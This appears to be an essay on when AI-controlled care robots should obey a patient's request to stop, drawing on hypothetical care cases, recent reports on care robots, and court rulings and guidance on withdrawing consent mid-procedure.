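# When an AI caregiver should obey a request to stop that may harm the person

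## The question, the machines and the basic terms

A care robot is a machine that physically or verbally assists a person who is ill, disabled or old, regardless of the software that controls it. Many care robots talk, watch or fetch things. Others help to lift, wash or exercise a person, and engineers are trying to build machines that do this with no human carer in the room. At some point the person receiving care will want it to stop, and will show this by saying "stop", crying out or pulling an arm away.

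A stop request is any word, gesture or movement that may mean the person wants the present care to end. This includes ambiguous signals such as a groan during exercise, which can be a refusal, a complaint or neither. Human carers deal with stop requests routinely, guided by law, training and their knowledge of the person. A machine needs some rule. The two simplest are to obey every stop request or to do whatever is best for the person, but each fails in ordinary cases.

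### Three cases

A stroke has left a patient with a stiff, painful shoulder. A physiotherapist has prescribed daily stretching, which a robotic arm carries out by moving the patient's arm slightly past the point of comfort and holding it there. The patient agreed to this morning's session, understanding its purpose and knowing it would hurt. Near the end of the movement, the patient says "stop". The machine can lower the arm within seconds, and nobody comes to harm today. But over weeks of shortened sessions, the shoulder may lose movement it might have kept.

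A lifting machine is carrying a man who cannot stand from his bed to his wheelchair. His mind is clear. Halfway across, he says "stop, put me down". His words are plain, but a machine that followed them literally would either freeze and leave him hanging or set him down on the floor. He needs a safe stopping point, the nearest position or moment at which care can stop without injuring him. Here that is either the mattress behind him or the seat ahead. Staying in bed can also harm him. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, list transfers from bed to chair among the measures that prevent pressure injuries, the sores that form where weight rests too long on the same skin.

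A woman with dementia has soiled herself, and a machine is washing her. She does not know what the machine is or why she is wet. She pushes the sponge away and says "no". One missed wash does little damage, but a week without washing may cause broken skin and an infection. Before her illness she was strict about cleanliness, and told her daughter never to let her go dirty.

The rule "always obey" fails first in the lift, where following the instruction literally is dangerous. A sensible revision is to let "obey" mean "go to the nearest safe stopping point and end there". But the woman with dementia would still go unwashed for as long as she keeps pushing the sponge away, even though she may be unable to think through her refusal.

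The rule "Always do what is best" handles her case better but gives the wrong answer for the stroke patient. If ten more minutes of stretching would help the shoulder, the machine keeps stretching the arm of a clear-headed adult who has told it to let go. A physiotherapist who did that would be acting unlawfully, however good the result. Having a say over one's own body may be part of what is best for a person, but then the rule no longer settles what to do, because someone still has to decide how much that say matters compared with the benefit to the shoulder.

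### What care robots do at the end of 2026

How urgent these cases are depends on what the machines can do. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 248 publications and sorted the robots roughly into two overlapping groups. Physically assistive robots fetch, carry and lift, or support a person's own movements. Socially assistive robots provide conversation and company. One example is Pepper, a talking humanoid that some care facilities use as a fitness instructor or storyteller. The difference matters for stop requests because a robot can stop talking at any moment without injuring anyone, but a robot that is holding someone up could injure them by letting go.

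Talking care robots have only just begun to reach private homes. For *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, the Associated Press reporter O'Brien (2026) visited Brian and Brenda Marquis in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian, who is 59, has had a brain injury since a car crash in 2012 and also has dementia. Several times a day, a wheeled robot, a Stretch 4 that the couple call Robbie, rolls into the living room. It asks him to answer yes or no to whether he wants to exercise now, and plays a workout video on its screen if he says yes. It also prompts him to eat, drink and take his medicine, and to wash once he has gone into the bathroom. Its gripper can hold out a water bottle, but the robot does not wash or lift him. The model costs nearly $30,000, and the couple have theirs through a publicly funded university research project.

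Little is lost by respecting a "no" in that living room, since the video just does not start. But reminding can become pressuring. The university that runs the project, UNH (2026), announced in September that its dementia-care robot had come through a series of tests in people's homes, and described it as generating health prompts and ensuring that people comply with them. A reminder to take a pill leaves the decision to the person. If a machine's job is to secure compliance, its designers have to choose whether it treats "no" as an obstacle, an answer or something in between, even though it never touches anyone.

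Care homes have more machines that deal with the body, and most of these are tools that carers use. Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省) surveyed care providers in the autumn of 2025 for *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026). Among residential facilities, 47.2% had monitoring devices, up from 30.0% three years earlier. Bathing aids were present in 26.2%, transfer aids in 15.8% and communication devices in 2.9%. The ministry defines a transfer aid as equipment that helps the carer lift, either worn by the carer or standing beside the bed. Ownership also overstates use, since 169 of the 903 providers that had acquired transfer aids no longer used them.

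China shows a similar pattern. *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern* (Chen, 2026) describes a home for the elderly in Wuzhen where a mobile shower system lets one carer bathe a bedridden resident, a job that used to take two. The remaining carer can still hear if the resident objects. The news site 凤凰网 reports in *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026) that Chinese firms have also launched machines meant to help with toileting, bathing, feeding and transfers, and that care homes in several places are trying out such products.

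With some physical machines, the user starts each action, which makes stopping easy. 人民網日本語版's *高齢者介護の現場に進出する「サイバー介護士」* (2026) describes a toilet robot that drives up when an old person presses a button, and a light exoskeleton, a powered frame worn under the clothes, that adds force when the wearer begins a step. The wearer can stop the exoskeleton by ceasing to walk. Stopping is harder with the shoulder, the lift and the wash because the machine makes the movement.

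Machines that do all of such a job alone are still prototypes. In August 2026 a care-robot contest in Beijing held its final in a working retirement community, with about 60 products on show. A two-armed robot there leaned over a mock care bed, put its arms round a person, lifted and turned them, and set them down on a chair, according to 北京日报's *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (2026). It can lift up to 90 kilograms, and its makers had previously tested it only in the laboratory. Miller and colleagues have used the Japanese robot AIREC to move a 15-kilogram mannequin from bed to wheelchair without human help. Humanoids in general remain rare. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts worldwide sales of full-size ones at about 7,000 in 2025, most of them for specialised uses and often steered remotely by a person. O'Brien also worries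 that a humanoid in a home may trip and fall on someone who cannot get out of the way.

Even some monitoring robots, which don't lift people, are still in trials. Kawasaki Heavy Industries began testing one in a Kobe care home in November 2026 and hopes to sell it in fiscal 2028, according to 神戸新聞's *川重が高齢者見守りロボットの実証実験始める* (2026).

Care robots' software is changing faster than their arms. General AI models, which developers train on large amounts of text, images and sound instead of on one task, now run parts of some robots. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes a nursing home in Shenzhen where robots chat, lead tai chi, deliver supplies and fold clothes. It quotes a market analyst who credits such models with the robots' growing ability to recognise emotions and start conversations. When a person asks a robot to stop, a fixed program can match the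 word "stop", but a general model may also estimate whether the person meant it. Designers then have to decide what the machine may do with that estimate.

### The basic terms

Medicine and law already have terms for these situations. Consent is a person's permission for something others would have no right to do without it, as when the stroke patient agrees in the morning to have the shoulder stretched. Withdrawal of consent means taking that permission back, which a person can do after care has begun.

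Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. Because it is specific to each decision, the woman with dementia may well be able to choose between a bath and a shower but unable to weigh what a week without either would do to her skin. Capacity can also come and go with fever, a new drug or the time of day.

Dissent is the usual term for unwillingness shown by someone who may lack capacity, such as a woman who pushes the sponge away while a carer washes her. It does not have the same legal force as a capable adult's refusal, but it is still evidence of what she feels. A carer who ignored it would be washing a frightened person by force.

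Somebody then has to decide for her, and there are two main standards for doing so. Best interests means deciding by what is good for her as a whole, including her wishes and feelings as well as her health. A carer might delay the wash for an hour because her terror now matters more than a short delay. Substituted judgment means deciding as she would have decided if she still had capacity. Her daughter, recalling how strict she was about cleanliness, might say that she would want the wash despite her protests. The standards often agree. When they conflict, it is usually over how much weight to give the person she is now against the person she used to be. A proxy is someone with legal authority to decide for a person who lacks capacity. The daughter may or may not be one, since being a relative does not confer that authority everywhere.

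Paternalism is overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. Soft paternalism overrides a choice that is not fully voluntary, as when a machine keeps hold of a man who, confused by a sedative, tries to climb out of its arms while it is lifting him. Hard paternalism overrides a fully voluntary choice, as when the machine goes on stretching the shoulder of a patient who has understood everything and refused. Many people who reject hard paternalism accept the soft kind, so it matters which choices count as fully voluntary, and this is difficult to settle when the person is in pain. If severe pain makes a choice less than voluntary, soft paternalism could justify overriding almost any refusal during a painful treatment, and patients would have the least protection when the treatment hurts most. If pain never has that effect, a cry to stop at the worst moment cancels a plan that the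 patient made calmly and may want back five minutes later.

### The starting point in law

A classic statement of American legal principle on capable adults comes from the Court of Appeals of New York in *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914). Mary Schloendorff entered the hospital in January 1908 with a stomach disorder. Some weeks later a physician found a lump, and the doctors told her they could not tell what it was without examining her under ether. By her account, she agreed to the examination but told the physician, and later the night nurse who prepared her and the doctor who gave the gas, that there must be no operation. While she was unconscious, the surgeons removed a fibroid tumour. Gangrene then developed in her left arm, which her witnesses blamed on the operation, and she lost some of her fingers. The doctors and many of the nurses disputed her story,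 but the appeal court had to take her account as true because the trial judge had directed a verdict for the hospital.

The court held that an adult of sound mind "has a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". A surgeon who operates without that person's consent commits an assault and owes damages for it. The court classed the wrong as trespass, not negligence. Lawyers now call it medical battery, the civil wrong of touching a patient for treatment without consent, even if the treatment is done well. The principle applied even though the tumour was real and the surgeon eminent. The court allowed one exception, for an emergency in which the patient is unconscious and the operation cannot wait for consent, but the three people above are all conscious.

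Schloendorff nevertheless lost. She had sued the hospital, and the court held that its doctors and nurses did not act as its servants when treating patients, so the fault was theirs alone. New York's highest court abandoned that rule in 1957. The judges also excused the night nurse, who had heard the refusal several times and told nobody, reasoning that nurses are taught strict obedience and had no reason to suspect a distinguished surgeon. They added that in another case a patient's "struggles or outcries" might alert the hospital's own staff to the wrong and make the hospital a party to it. So even in 1914 a patient could refuse without words, and people other than the surgeon could be answerable for ignoring the refusal.

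Her refusal was still easy to interpret. She gave it calmly and in advance, nobody questioned her capacity to decide, and leaving the tumour alone that afternoon would not have caused her immediate injury. The harder cases lack one or more of these conditions. It is unclear whether the stroke patient's "stop" is a refusal or a request to pause or go more gently. For the man in mid-air, the question is whether care can stop safely, and where. For the woman in the bath, the questions are whether she is able to decide and whether her earlier wishes count against her present ones. The shoulder patient's morning agreement also raises the second question, to a lesser extent. In all three cases, somebody else may want to overrule the person, such as a physiotherapist, a daughter, the manager of a care home or the company that wrote the software, and the remaining question is which of them may do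 so.

Some of these questions must be answered faster than others. A lifting machine has perhaps a second to respond to a shout. That is enough time to slow down and head for the nearest safe surface, but far too little to assess anyone's capacity or look up who holds legal authority. People can settle much of that before the lift begins, or once the man is sitting down.

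## How courts treat a patient who says stop during a procedure

Mary Schloendorff said no before her operation began. A doctor is in a different position when a patient agrees to a treatment, finds it unbearable and objects halfway through, because the doctor started with permission. The Georgia Court of Appeals considered such a case in *Mims v. Boland* (1964) and found no earlier rulings on the question in any jurisdiction. It held that the patient can still withdraw consent, and set out a test for when a doctor who continues anyway must pay damages. Later courts call this the Mims test, and several American jurisdictions have adopted it or something close to it.

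### The Mims test

The patient in that case had a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties. In August 1959 she came for an examination that required barium, a substance that shows up on X-rays, inside her bowel. She expected to swallow it, as she had before, but a technician began putting it in through the colostomy. By her account, she told him she knew how to insert the tube without pain and tried to take it from him, but he refused to let her. She warned him that she had little bowel left and could not hold so much. As the barium went in, she begged him and a doctor not to give her any more. She shook so badly that they held her on the table.

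She sued for battery, so the case depended on whether she had consented, not on how well the staff had done the examination. The judges found that she had consented to the examination, and they found no evidence that her consent excluded the enema once she learned of it. They then had to decide whether she had withdrawn her consent.

Under the test they devised, a patient has to prove two things. The first is that the patient's words or actions came from a clear and rational mind, allowed no other interpretation, and left reasonable people in no doubt that consent had ended. The second is that it was medically possible to stop at that point without harm to the patient's life or health, which the patient can prove only with medical evidence.

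The woman lost on both points. The judges held that her testimony showed only that she was in pain and disagreed with how the staff were giving the enema. No doctor had testified that it was possible to stop the examination at any stage.

The judges wanted a test that doctors could know in advance, because a doctor whose patient protests midway faces legal risk either way. Stopping could kill the patient and lead to a malpractice suit or even a prosecution, while carrying on could lead to a suit for battery. The judges set the standard high because they feared that anything lower would expose doctors to endless harassment, with a possible lawsuit after every treatment that was not a complete success.

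It is hard to accept how the court applied the clarity condition to this patient. Someone who begs for no more barium has asked for the barium to stop. Her words could be read as objecting to the amount and not to the examination, but a standard that rejects her request for that reason requires a person in agony to find a sentence with only one meaning. The court had stronger grounds on feasibility, where she had offered no evidence.

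The Georgia ruling also seems to clash with the remark in Schloendorff's case that a patient's struggles or outcries might alert hospital staff to a wrong, but the two patients had not both consented. Schloendorff said she had never agreed to the operation, so an outcry would have confirmed her refusal. The Georgia patient had agreed, so an outcry had to cancel that consent, which the judges treated as continuing until something unmistakable ended it.

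### Which words are clear enough

The closest case to a care robot involved an automatic blood-pressure cuff that inflated at set intervals and could not register what the patient said. Staff could also trigger an extra inflation. The Supreme Court of Kentucky decided the case, *Shirley Coulter and Thomas Coulter v. J. Kent Thomas, M.D.*, in 2000. Shirley Coulter, who was 53, had gone to an outpatient centre in Louisville in 1992 for a 15-minute operation to remove a mass from her lower eyelid, and a nurse had put the cuff on her arm.

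Coulter testified that the cuff's first inflation caused extreme pain and that she said, "Take it off. I can't stand it." The cuff began to inflate again almost at once, and she again cried out for someone to remove it. She said that several minutes passed and the cuff inflated once more before anyone did. The doctor and nurse remembered her complaining that the cuff was tight, but they recalled only two inflations before they took it off. The nurse conceded that she might have triggered an extra cycle, as she would normally do if a reading looked unreliable.

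The staff said they were not alarmed because patients often complain about these cuffs. Coulter thought they ignored her because they had labelled her a complainer, and the defence brief listed her other complaints, about the cold room, the cold electrodes and the anaesthetic injection. Another surgeon later found bleeding around a nerve in that arm and permanent injury. The defence disputed that the cuff caused this, since the cuff was above the elbow and the bleeding was below it.

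The trial judge let the jury consider negligence but not battery, and the jury found for the defendants. Kentucky's highest court adopted the Mims test and, by five votes to two, sent the battery claim back for trial, without finding that a battery had taken place. It held that a jury could treat "take it off" as a clear withdrawal of consent if it believed Coulter. It was easy to show that removing the cuff was feasible, since the staff did remove it and the operation went on without complications.

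The majority said the Georgia case was different because the patient there had never clearly asked anyone to remove the tube. Justice Wintersheimer dissented, joined by Justice Johnstone. He thought that the jury had believed the doctor and nurse, and that even the words Coulter reported were not enough to revoke consent.

Two of the seven judges found that Coulter's words fell short, which is a problem for a standard meant to leave no room for doubt. The dissenters gave little explanation, but the request is ambiguous, because Coulter objected to the cuff and not to the surgery. The majority's approach deals with this sensibly, since a patient can withdraw consent to one part of the care while the rest goes on, as the eyelid operation did. The man in the lift might likewise be objecting to a strap that is cutting into his thigh and be content to continue to the wheelchair.

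Courts have been reluctant to treat a wordless sound as a withdrawal of consent. In *Prince v. Esposito* (2006), a Georgia Court of Appeals case, a man said that his chiropractor, while adjusting his back, pushed down so hard that his arms and legs almost came off the table. He gasped but did not speak. The court held that nobody could reasonably take a gasp to mean that he had withdrawn consent, and it briefly dismissed his argument that the push came too suddenly for him to object. That argument still has some force outside the law of damages, because a right to withdraw is of little use against a movement that is over before the person can speak. By contrast, a machine that stretches a shoulder slowly leaves the person time to object.

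In *Yoder v. Cotton* (2008), Randy Yoder sued over an independent medical examination, an assessment by a doctor who was not treating him. The doctor had manipulated his shoulder, and Yoder had complained of discomfort. A lower court ruled for the doctor without a trial, and the Supreme Court of Nebraska upheld that judgment because a complaint of discomfort was not an unequivocal withdrawal of consent.

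Nebraska softened the test slightly. Georgia had required that the patient's words allow no other inference at all, while Nebraska requires only that they allow no other *reasonable* interpretation. A doctor in Nebraska therefore cannot rely on a far-fetched reading of what the patient said. Judges there were still citing the decision in an appeal filed in 2024.

The Massachusetts Appeals Court case *Zaleskas v. Brigham and Women's Hospital* (2020) shows that much can depend on a single word. Donna Zaleskas had terminal cancer and severe pain in her left leg, and in August 2011 her doctor ordered X-rays. The lead technologist told her mother and sister that he would stop if the pain became too much, but refused to let the sister stay in the room. From outside the door, they heard Zaleskas pleading, "please, please, please". He later told them that he had stopped after five of the six images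 ordered, but the record indicates that he took all six. The X-rays showed a new fracture. Zaleskas died six days after they were taken.

In sworn testimony more than five years later, neither relative could say for certain that the patient had used the word "stop". But the sister had written an email in the early hours after the X-rays that described the patient begging staff to stop. In its report of the family's complaint, the hospital recorded that she had begged them to "please stop". The lead technologist maintained that the patient never asked. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence.

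The appeal court revived the battery claim and left the disputed facts for trial. It held, as the Nebraska court had, that complaints of pain and discomfort do not withdraw consent, but that a jury could find that "stop", or words to that effect, withdrew it in these circumstances. In support, the court cited a federal case from Alabama in which a claim depended on whether a woman had revoked her consent by screaming for someone to stop inserting an intravenous line. The court also held that the family did not need a medical expert to prove that stopping was feasible, since any layperson can understand that an X-ray session may end early.

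It also cited *Pugsley v. Privette* (Virginia, 1980), in which the patient did not have to say "stop" to withdraw consent. She told her surgeon that she did not want the operation unless a particular second surgeon was present, and he operated anyway. Virginia's highest court upheld the jury's verdict for her, holding that a patient may withdraw consent if she does so in time and unequivocally. So consent can depend on a condition and end when someone disregards it. A care home resident who says "not unless my daughter is here" may be setting such a condition.

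Not every state recognises a battery claim based on withdrawn consent. The Massachusetts judges listed *Linog v. Yampolsky* (South Carolina, 2008) as a contrary decision without discussing it, but lawyers have argued in South Carolina's courts that the state does recognise such a claim.

Under these rulings, the stroke patient does not withdraw the morning's agreement by saying that the stretch hurts, but may well withdraw it by saying "stop", unless the listener has good reason to think the word meant something else.

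### Whether it is too late to stop

Even a clear request to stop does not help a patient if the procedure has gone too far to break off. The central issue in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *Kimberly Schreiber v. Physicians Insurance Company of Wisconsin* (1999) was when a procedure reaches that point.

Janice Schreiber had given birth twice by caesarean section. For her third delivery, in 1987, her obstetrician, Paul Figge, recommended a vaginal birth, and she agreed. She thought she could change her mind during labour, but he thought the decision was final unless a medical reason for surgery arose. At eight in the morning she told him she had changed her mind and wanted a caesarean. He urged her to continue, and half an hour later broke her waters to speed up the labour. She then developed an excruciating abdominal pain, unlike her contractions or anything she had felt in her earlier labours,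 and sent her husband to find the nurse and ask the nurse to repeat her request.

At one o'clock she asked Figge twice more. He replied curtly that if he performed a caesarean on every woman who wanted one, all deliveries would be caesareans. She was upset and intimidated, and did not ask again when he returned at two. He took her silence as agreement. At 3:40 the baby's heart rate dropped because the mother's uterus had ruptured. Figge operated just after four, but the lack of oxygen left her daughter Kimberly unable to speak or to move below the neck. Both sides accepted that Kimberly would have been healthy if she had been delivered before 3:29. Figge testified that he would probably have agreed to the request if her mother had kept asking.

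The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the trial judge's ruling that the patient could not change her decision once labour began unless the medical situation changed. It accepted that almost every procedure has a point of no return, but refused to place it at the start. That point varies by procedure, and until it comes the patient can withdraw consent as long as another medically acceptable course remains. A caesarean was available all day, and Figge eventually delivered the baby that way. The judges did not require the patient to say "I revoke". She had asked three times in person and once through the nurse, and they could not see what more she might have done.

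The family sued under Wisconsin's informed-consent statute, which the courts treat as a matter of negligence rather than battery, so the judges did not have to apply the Mims test. The court also warned that it was not giving patients a right to demand any treatment they like. But its account of feasibility is more useful than Georgia's because it focuses on what alternatives remain at a given moment. Applied to the lift, it suggests that the man can change his mind about being in the wheelchair while the bed is still within reach. Once he is nearer the seat than the mattress, setting him down there may be the quickest way to end the lift, and he can still ask to go back to bed from the wheelchair.

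An emergency can remove the alternatives. In 2015 an English judge decided a claim by a Mrs Connolly, who had gone into hospital for an angiogram, an examination of the heart's arteries. According to *Connolly v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust*, a summary by the London barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, the doctors first tried to pass a thin tube through an artery in her arm. She had a spasm and pain, and a second attempt failed, so they gave her a painkiller and went in through the groin. Early in the procedure they found a blocked artery that threatened her life, and they went on to operate to open it. An artery wall tore, and she needed two more stents at another hospital.

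She sued for negligence, claiming that she had withdrawn her consent before the doctors went in through the groin. The judge found that she had not shown this, and that the painkillers and sedation had in any case left her without the capacity to withdraw consent. He added that once the emergency arose, the staff could reasonably carry on because stopping would have killed her.

The finding on sedation should worry anyone who designs care that involves pain. Staff gave Mrs Connolly drugs to help her through the procedure, and the same drugs took away her legal power to stop it. If a home robot sedates a patient before a difficult transfer, its makers will have created the grounds for discounting the patient's objections.

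Claimants in England often argue such cases in negligence rather than battery, but lack of consent still matters in negligence. In *Border v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2015), as quoted by Mental Health Law Online, the Court of Appeal held that inserting a cannula, a thin tube for injections, into a woman's arm without her consent was a breach of duty.

*Connolly* leaves open what the doctors should have done if the patient had been clear-headed and insisted on stopping. In the footnoted discussion that also dealt with experts, the Massachusetts Appeals Court cited *Shine v. Vega* (1999), where the state's highest court held that medical staff must respect a refusal by a patient capable of consenting, even in an emergency and even if the treatment could save the patient's life. That holding looks incompatible with a test under which a withdrawal of consent fails whenever stopping would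 be detrimental to health.

The conflict shrinks if one separates two kinds of harm. Stopping can itself injure the patient, as when a surgeon walks away from an open wound, or it can leave the patient without the benefit of the remaining treatment, as when a fracture stays undiagnosed. The wording of the Mims test covers both. Taken literally, it would almost never allow a patient to withdraw from a treatment that was doing some good, which is when a clear-headed refusal needs protection.

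Canadian law handles this better, at least on one reading. In *Ciarlariello v. Schacter* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a patient's right to decide about treatment includes the right to have it stopped midway. The court made an exception for cases where the medical evidence shows that stopping would threaten the patient's life or cause immediate and serious health problems. The law professor Bélanger-Hardy (1993) argues in *Le consentement aux actes médicaux et le droit à l'autodétermination* that this exception should be read narrowly, so that a doctor may close a wound or take out a catheter but may not continue the treatment against the patient's will.

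On that reading, the machine should obey the stroke patient, because any harm to the shoulder would come from going without treatment, which a capable adult may choose to bear. With the man in the lift, it may continue, but only to a safe stopping point, because letting go of him would itself injure him. The Massachusetts judges made a similar allowance when they considered damages. If Zaleskas's family won at trial, the award was to exclude the pain of moving her back to her bed, since she would have had to be moved anyway.

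Courts have separately considered who must prove that stopping was possible. Steven Levin went to the US Naval Hospital on Guam for cataract surgery and said he withdrew his consent at least twice, once on seeing the equipment in the operating room and again after the anaesthetic. The surgeon operated, and Levin was left with a clouded cornea. In *Levin v. United States* (2016), he argued before the Supreme Court of Guam that the doctor should have to prove that stopping was not feasible. The court rejected this, citing the Georgia judges' fear of harassment, and adopted Nebraska's wording of the test. It also declined to consider the government's claims about Levin's mental condition because the court that referred the question had left them out.

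But Levin had a point, because a patient on an operating table can't easily tell when the surgeon could have stopped, and the surgeon can. *Coulter v. Thomas* and the Massachusetts case eased the patient's burden where the procedure could obviously be stopped, since a cuff can be taken off and an X-ray session can end. In less obvious cases, the patient has to pay for an expert.

### What happens after the stop

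In both the Wisconsin and the Canadian case, the injury depended on what happened after the moment of stopping, though most arguments about a stop request concern the moment itself.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin described withdrawing consent as leaving a blank slate. The doctor no longer has permission to continue, and the doctor and patient have to plan again from the options that remain. The change of mind is enough to require the doctor to explain those options and their present risks, even if nothing has changed medically. Colorado's highest court had taken a narrower view in 1997, under which a doctor who has explained a procedure properly need not do so again unless a substantial new risk appears.

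The judges then had to decide whether the failure to talk had caused the injury. Courts normally consider what a reasonable patient would have chosen with better information. That was unnecessary here and could have been absurd, because Janice Schreiber had already said several times what she wanted.

In Ciarlariello's case, a patient told her doctors to stop a test and later gave permission a second time. Ciarlariello, a 49-year-old maintenance worker at a Toronto hospital, had bleeding around the brain. To find its source, doctors ran a catheter up from her groin and injected dye into her arteries. During the second such examination, she began to moan and cry out, breathed too fast and drew up her legs. A doctor moved at once to stop the catheter from breaking inside her. When she got her breath back, she said that was enough and told them to stop the test. They pulled the catheter part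 of the way out and calmed her.

About ten minutes later a doctor explained that only one artery remained, which would take five minutes, and asked whether they could go on. She said they could. A very rare reaction to the last injection left her almost completely paralysed.

Her family lost in all three courts. The trial judge found that she had suspended her consent and then revived it, and that the doctors did not need to explain the risks again because they had not changed. The appeal court treated the decision to continue the procedure as a matter of medical judgment. The Supreme Court put the patient's right to decide first, but reached the same result because she had agreed to continue and the doctors had explained the risks several times before.

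Bélanger-Hardy accepts that the doctors were not liable but thinks they should have acted differently. The patient was lying on an examination table with a catheter in her groin, surrounded by staff, ten minutes after a severe panic. The doctor asked her for permission to continue rather than offering her a choice between continuing and stopping. Bélanger-Hardy calls this a mild form of manipulation. She would have liked the doctors to leave the room and let the patient's daughter or a social worker help her think it over.

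A robot could easily repeat both mistakes. If it pauses the stretch, waits thirty seconds and resumes when it hears nothing, it treats silence as agreement, as Figge did at two o'clock, even though the patient may have given up. If it announces that there are only two minutes left and that the patient is doing very well, it is pressing the patient to agree, and it can do this at every session without tiring. Asking "shall I carry on, or finish here for today?" would be easy and would leave the choice with the patient.

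### From paying damages to pausing

A machine that followed the Mims test would be easy to build, but it would be a very bad carer because the test was written for a different purpose. The machine would continue through groans, gasps and complaints of pain. It would stop only when it was practically certain both that a clear-headed person meant to end the treatment and that ending it would do no harm.

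In a civil case, a court looks back at a completed event and decides whether one person owes another money. Uncertainty generally counts in the defendant's favour. A carer in the middle of a procedure has to decide what to do next and, unlike a court, can pause and find out what the patient meant.

The two standards can differ widely, as a simple calculation shows. Let *p* be the probability that a sound or gesture is a refusal, *W* how bad it is to carry on against a real refusal, and *D* how bad it is to pause when there was none. The expected loss is *p* × *W* from carrying on and (1 − *p*) × *D* from pausing, so pausing is better whenever *p* is greater than *D* ÷ (*D* + *W*). If overriding a refusal is twenty times as bad as a needless pause, the threshold is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The figure of twenty is only an illustration, but no plausible figure for a shoulder stretch brings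 the threshold anywhere near the certainty that Georgia requires.

Good clinicians already stop and check when a patient seems to object. In the Massachusetts case, the lead technologist denied that Zaleskas had asked him to stop, but testified that it is never reasonable to continue an X-ray once a patient has indicated a wish to stop. The defence said that technologists generally stop and assess the patient. Under English guidance quoted by 39 Essex Chambers, it is good practice to stop where possible and find out what is wrong, although an apparent objection may be only a cry of pain. Bélanger-Hardy advises doctors to stop if they have the slightest doubt about whether a patient is trying to withdraw consent. This is consistent with the rule on damages, because a doctor may have had a duty to pause and check without owing anything for battery.

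The harassment argument is also weaker for machines, and it was never strongly supported. The Georgia Court of Appeals feared an endless stream of lawsuits, though it had just looked for one of that kind and found none. Patients may have held back because no court had yet said they could sue. The Supreme Court of Guam repeated the worry half a century later without citing evidence that the suits had come.

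The fear was plausible because a surgeon may have only seconds to interpret a cry, stopping can be dangerous, and witnesses will later disagree about who said what. A stretching robot can often pause within a second with little harm, and if it keeps a recording, nobody has to rely on a relative's memory of what was said five years earlier.

The companies that make and operate such machines could still face unfounded claims from patients who blame the sessions for a shoulder that did not improve. But a company that has the sensor data can show much more easily than the patient whether the machine could have stopped. Levin's argument about the burden of proof is therefore more persuasive for robots than it was for his surgeon, and a court could accept it for robots without changing the rule for doctors.

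But pausing harms patients too. The Georgia judges recognized that a patient may die or be harmed if a doctor stops midway, and pausing can do lesser harm in ordinary care. A lift that halts at every gasp keeps a frightened man in the air longer. A wash that stops and starts leaves a woman wet and cold, and may distress her more than a quick one would. Even removing Coulter's cuff had a drawback, since the surgeon finished the operation without those blood-pressure readings. A shoulder robot that backed off at each groan might never move the joint far enough for the stretch to help, so the patient would endure painful treatment every day with little benefit.

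In the arithmetic above, the reply is that *D* is often larger than it looks, especially when pauses add up. If pausing in mid-air is as bad as carrying on against a refusal, the threshold rises from 5% to 50%. That is a good argument against using a single setting for all tasks, and for a lift that slows down but keeps moving towards a safe surface while it checks what the man wants. It is a much weaker argument for continuing after a plain spoken request. A patient who says "stop" during a stretch has made a clear request, not an ambiguous noise, and can say in two seconds if the pause was unnecessary.

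The old finding that complaints of pain do not withdraw consent may be more useful for care robots than it was in the courtroom. If a groan leaves the consent given that morning in place, the robot can ease off, check that the patient is all right and resume after a simple yes, without explaining the whole treatment again. If the patient says "stop", that consent has probably ended, and the robot needs new consent before it moves the arm again. This keeps needless pauses short, because the full conversation that Wisconsin requires is needed only when the patient has actually refused.

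These rulings offer little help in the case of the woman with dementia. The Mims test determines when a patient has withdrawn valid consent, and she may never have been able to give it. Neither her "no" nor any "yes" the machine obtained before it started to wash her would meet the requirement of a clear and rational mind.

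## Treatments in which pain is expected

The stroke patient, unlike the woman with dementia, gave valid consent this morning, knowing that the stretching would hurt. Because the patient expected pain, a later "stop" is harder to interpret. A cry of pain is a sign that something is wrong if the procedure should be painless, but patients groan and protest during ordinary sessions of a treatment that always hurts, and a carer who hears this every day may miss a refusal.

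A person who says "stop" during a painful treatment may be refusing it or asking the caregiver to be gentler. They may also still want the treatment but be pleading for a painkiller. Or they may just be crying out, much as people swear when something hurts, and would be surprised if the caregiver stopped.

People who agree to a painful treatment also rely on somebody's forecast of the pain, which can be badly wrong. *From pain gaslighting to gender biases in women's accounts of hysteroscopy* examines what women wrote about having a camera passed into the womb. Staff had told one of them it was like a smear test, and she fainted afterwards. *Analgesia without sedatives during colonoscopies* concludes that nobody can predict how much pain a particular patient will feel during a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. So a person who agreed to a painful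 treatment may say "stop" because it hurts more than they agreed to.

### What official guidance tells clinicians

England's Department of Health covers objections during treatment in its 2009 *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment (second edition)*, which 39 Essex Chambers reproduce in part. It tells the practitioner to stop if possible, find out what is wrong, and explain what will follow if the procedure is left unfinished. If the objection was only a cry of pain, the practitioner may be able to reassure the person and continue with their consent. If stopping would genuinely put the person's life at risk, the practitioner may be entitled to continue until the risk has passed.

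The remark about cries of pain comes after the instruction to stop, so it is not permission to keep working while the person cries out. The clinician stops and asks to find out whether the sound was only a cry of pain, and even if it was, still needs the person's agreement to go on.

The Department of Health issued this edition as an interim measure while it reviewed consent across the health service, and its web page lists no update since August 2009. Other bodies have newer documents. Public Health Wales' *Consent to Examination or Treatment Policy* (2026) applies the Welsh national policy, now in its third version, to its own staff. *Guideline for obtaining valid consent for gastrointestinal endoscopy procedures* (Everett, Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) gives detailed advice to British endoscopists, the clinicians who examine the gut with cameras. An update from the British Society of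 Gastroenterology (BSG, 2023) builds on newer rules about shared decisions and what patients value.

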